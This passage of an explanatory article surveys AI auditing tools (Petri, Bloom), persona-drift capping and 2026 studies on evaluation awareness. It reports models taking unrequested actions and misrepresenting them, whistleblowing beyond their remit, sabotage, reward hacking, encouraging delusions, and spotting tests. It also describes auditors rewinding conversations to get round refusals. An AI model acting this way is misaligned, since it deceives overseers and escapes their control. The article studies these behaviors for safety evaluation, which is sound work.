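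One objection is that the assistant may not be defined well enough to be worth stabilizing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects persona drift to a 2025 argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps from its training data. If that is right, capping keeps the model close to the character that resulted, which may not be the one its developers intended.

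Some drift is also harmless or useful. A novelist's request for a rougher, more ironic voice is the kind that moves a model away from the assistant persona, and none of the four benchmarks tests fiction. Capping still allows some role-play. In the insider-trading conversation, capped Qwen accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Lu and colleagues also don't want models to flatly deny that an AI could have experiences. They objected to Qwen's uncapped answers because the model seemed to be flattering the user instead of thinking seriously about the question.

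Frontier models may need a method other than activation capping. According to the essay *Coherence, Not Conformity*, Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research, wrote on X that Claude seems to have a much richer default persona. The experiments didn't include Claude. Lu and colleagues don't settle how to use capping in a real product, or whether stabilizing the persona during training would work better.

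## Testing model behavior with Petri and Bloom

Activation capping requires access to a model's internals, so only the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 can use it on those models. Petri and Bloom don't need this access, so outsiders can use them to test almost any model.

### How a Petri audit works

One of Petri's built-in seed instructions tests whether the target will flatter a user who is having a manic episode. The instruction is a single paragraph, and the auditor fills in the rest, including the user's character and the target's system prompt.

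The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, which it often does after a refusal. For example, if the target refuses a blunt request at turn 6, the auditor can go back to turn 4 and lead up to the request more gradually. The target will have no record of having refused.

Rewinding helps Petri find bad behavior but makes it harder to measure how common that behavior is. If the target refuses in the first of three branches and complies in the other two, a researcher could count one refusal (it refused at some point), a third of a refusal (the average) or none (it complied in the last branch).

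The judge scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions and cites specific messages to justify each score. Petri's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes 38 dimensions, more than 170 seeds and a default limit of 30 turns. Anthropic has found Petri most useful when researchers also read the transcripts carefully.

### The 2025 pilot and the whistleblowing study

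Anthropic demonstrated Petri in October 2025 by running 111 seeds on 14 leading models. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Kimi K2 were among the worst.

Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", partly because 111 scenarios leave many unusual situations untested. Sonnet 4.5 also often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its low score harder to interpret. Anthropic built both the test and the model that ranked first. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have overtaken all the models in it.

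In the pilot, some models also tried to blow the whistle on their simulated employers without being asked. To study this, Anthropic gave models a routine task at a fictional organization, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and placed evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. It then changed one feature of the scenario at a time.

Whistleblowing usually fell most when the system prompt gave the model less freedom to act on its own. It also fell when the organization's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original scenario, at about 0.8. GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 0.25, and its score dropped below 0.05 when it had less freedom.

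Some models reported the organization even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A secret memo about dumping something in the ocean resembles the start of a whistleblower story. If Anthropic is right, the test partly measured how models respond to an obvious plot, which might be absent in a real office.

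### Petri 2.0 and 3.0

Another problem with artificial scenarios is evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Reducing evaluation awareness was a major aim of Petri 2.0, released in January 2026.

Some clues are part of what a scenario tests. For example, testing whether a model abuses its authority requires giving it some authority. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or an obviously planted temptation. To reduce the avoidable clues, Anthropic rewrote existing seeds with more background detail and subtler opportunities for bad behavior. It also added a classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems unrealistic.

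On Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that voiced suspicion in 20% of audits before the changes would do so in about 10.5% after them. The figures cover only suspicions that models stated. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

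The changes also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the team read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the subtler temptations. A lower score could therefore mean either that a model resisted a temptation or that it didn't notice it.

Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior.

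In May 2026, Anthropic announced Petri 3.0 and the tool's transfer to Meridian Labs. The new version lets researchers modify the auditor and target independently, and connects Petri to Bloom. An add-on called Dish makes tests of coding agents (models that write and run code with some independence) more realistic. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target runs inside real products such as Claude Code, with their actual system prompts and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them.

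Michala also co-authored version 2.0, where he is second of three authors. This is better evidence of a substantial role than his middle position on the original release. Meridian Labs gives no author list for version 3.0, so there is no basis for crediting Michala with it. Meridian Labs describes that version as a collaboration with the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

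Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) mentions other uses, including an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

### How Bloom measures a behavior

Petri can uncover an alarming conversation without showing whether it was a fluke. Bloom helps to settle that, and Gupta and colleagues divide its work into four stages:

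1. **Understanding.** A model reads the researcher's description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and explains how the behavior works and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** It writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behavior out. For a test of whether models encourage delusions, one scenario could involve a user who believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and any tools, until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
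4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom doesn't rewind conversations. Each run counts once, which makes it possible to calculate an elicitation rate:

$$\text{elicitation rate} = \frac{\text{conversations scoring 7 or more}}{\text{all conversations}}$$

If 23 of 100 conversations score 7 or more, the rate is 23%. Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behavior, so this rate doesn't tell us what share of real users would see it. With 100 independent conversations, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a model at 23% may be no better than one at 27%.

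The cutoff at 7 also loses some information. A model that scores 6 every time has an elicitation rate of 0% and an average score of 6, while one that scores 9 in 23 of 100 conversations and 1 in the rest has a rate of 23% but an average of 2.84. Bloom can also report averages, which are worth checking.

The team released four benchmarks along with the tool:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Turns |
|---|---|---|
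| Delusional sycophancy | Encouraging a user's delusions | 5 |
| Instructed long-horizon sabotage | Carrying out a hidden harmful goal when told to | 15 |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or replacement | 5 |
| Self-preferential bias | Favoring itself when it should judge neutrally | 1 |

They ran each benchmark on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations per model, or 19,200 conversations in all. Designing and generating the benchmarks took only a few days. In the sabotage benchmark, the model has explicit instructions to pursue the harmful goal, so a high score shows that it can and will follow them, not that it would sabotage anything on its own.

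Bloom is less suitable for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a program works, because the judge may not be able to verify the answer. It also can't capture behavior that depends on real consequences, since its users and tools are simulated.

### Checking Bloom's scores

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models whose behavior they had altered, because nobody knows how often a model would really show a given behavior. They wrote system prompts that gave Claude models ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered. Neither the model running the conversations nor the judge could see the system prompts.

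Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the original for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the original model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom had no difference to detect.

But this was a fairly easy test, because the altered models were instructed to show their quirks. Anthropic ran a harder test of its own pre-release audit, using three models altered to be saboteurs. Its automated auditing agent exposed only one, and a human auditor caught the other two by reading transcripts.

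To check the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that two judges ranked the transcripts in the same order.

A judge could rank transcripts in the right order and still score them too harshly. If it gave every transcript one point more than a human would, its correlation with human scores would be perfect, but every 6 would become a 7 and the elicitation rate would rise. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends. They also acknowledge that they had refined the judge's instructions based on the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably helped the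 models rank highest.

### How the auditor affects the result

The rollout model, which runs the conversation, can matter as much as the judge. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four rollout models. The model with the growing-enthusiasm quirk scored about 6 points higher than the original model with three of them, but only about 1 point higher with GPT-5, so a researcher who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

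Slater and colleagues found similar differences in Petri. They tested for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In some audits, they gave the auditor either a real codebase for inspiration or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. Each score in the table is an average of about 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
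|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranges from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on the auditor and what it has read. The transcripts probably account for little of the high scores, because giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract had most of the same effect. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

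The three judges in this study agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before a study begins. A Petri or Bloom score is hard to interpret without knowing which models and settings produced it.

### Evaluation awareness in 2026

In Bloom's benchmarks from December 2025, only Grok 4 and three Claude models regularly voiced suspicion that they were in a test. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore also showed a copy of the target model one Petri transcript and one real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the model picks the Petri transcript, so it would be 50% if the model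 couldn't tell them apart.

In side-by-side comparisons with real conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the ordinary Petri audit as the real one only 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion during audits, but since it could almost always identify the real conversation when asked, its silence is weak evidence that it took the audits for real. Spotting a fake in a side-by-side comparison is easier than noticing one unprompted, though, so these results probably overstate how often models recognize audits while being audited.

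The researchers then had a copy of the target criticize the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic version. This raised the win rates to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%, in the same order. The audits also strayed further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. In coding audits, Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but didn't reduce the suspicion models voiced. Ahlqvist and colleagues call measuring evaluation awareness "an unsolved problem".

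Starting from a real conversation seems to work better. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real coding sessions partway and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. A judge then compared the results with other real sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for Petri audits built from scratch. These figures aren't comparable with the previous ones because the judge was not a copy of each target.

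In 900 continued sessions with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, no model said outright that it was in a test, and models expressed some uncertainty about it in only five transcripts. This result is encouraging, but the method needs real sessions to start from, and Lim and Neo tried it only on coding. Neither study included the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

### Whether realism makes models look better or worse

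*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that artificial tests can make models look worse. The more common worry is that models behave too well in tests because they recognize them. The study audited Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave tended to bring that rate close to zero.

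Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the original cases to overeagerness, meaning that the models took a role or goal too far. The models that blew the whistle over clean water may similarly have been playing along with a story. If sabotage disappears when a scenario becomes more believable, the original rate was probably inflated. But a model that stops sabotaging only because the nudges were removed may still misbehave when a real user or situation pushes it in the same way. A rate near zero in 17 scenarios is also weak evidence about rare behavior elsewhere.

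Making audits more realistic also had mixed effects in other studies. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, the real codebase cut reward hacking sharply when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but this may be because it limited the auditor's creativity. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, concerning behavior rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had tended to refuse blatantly harmful requests, but it went along with them more often when they were hidden in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. In the more realistic audits, it could usually reach a person in charge, and it raised its concerns internally instead.
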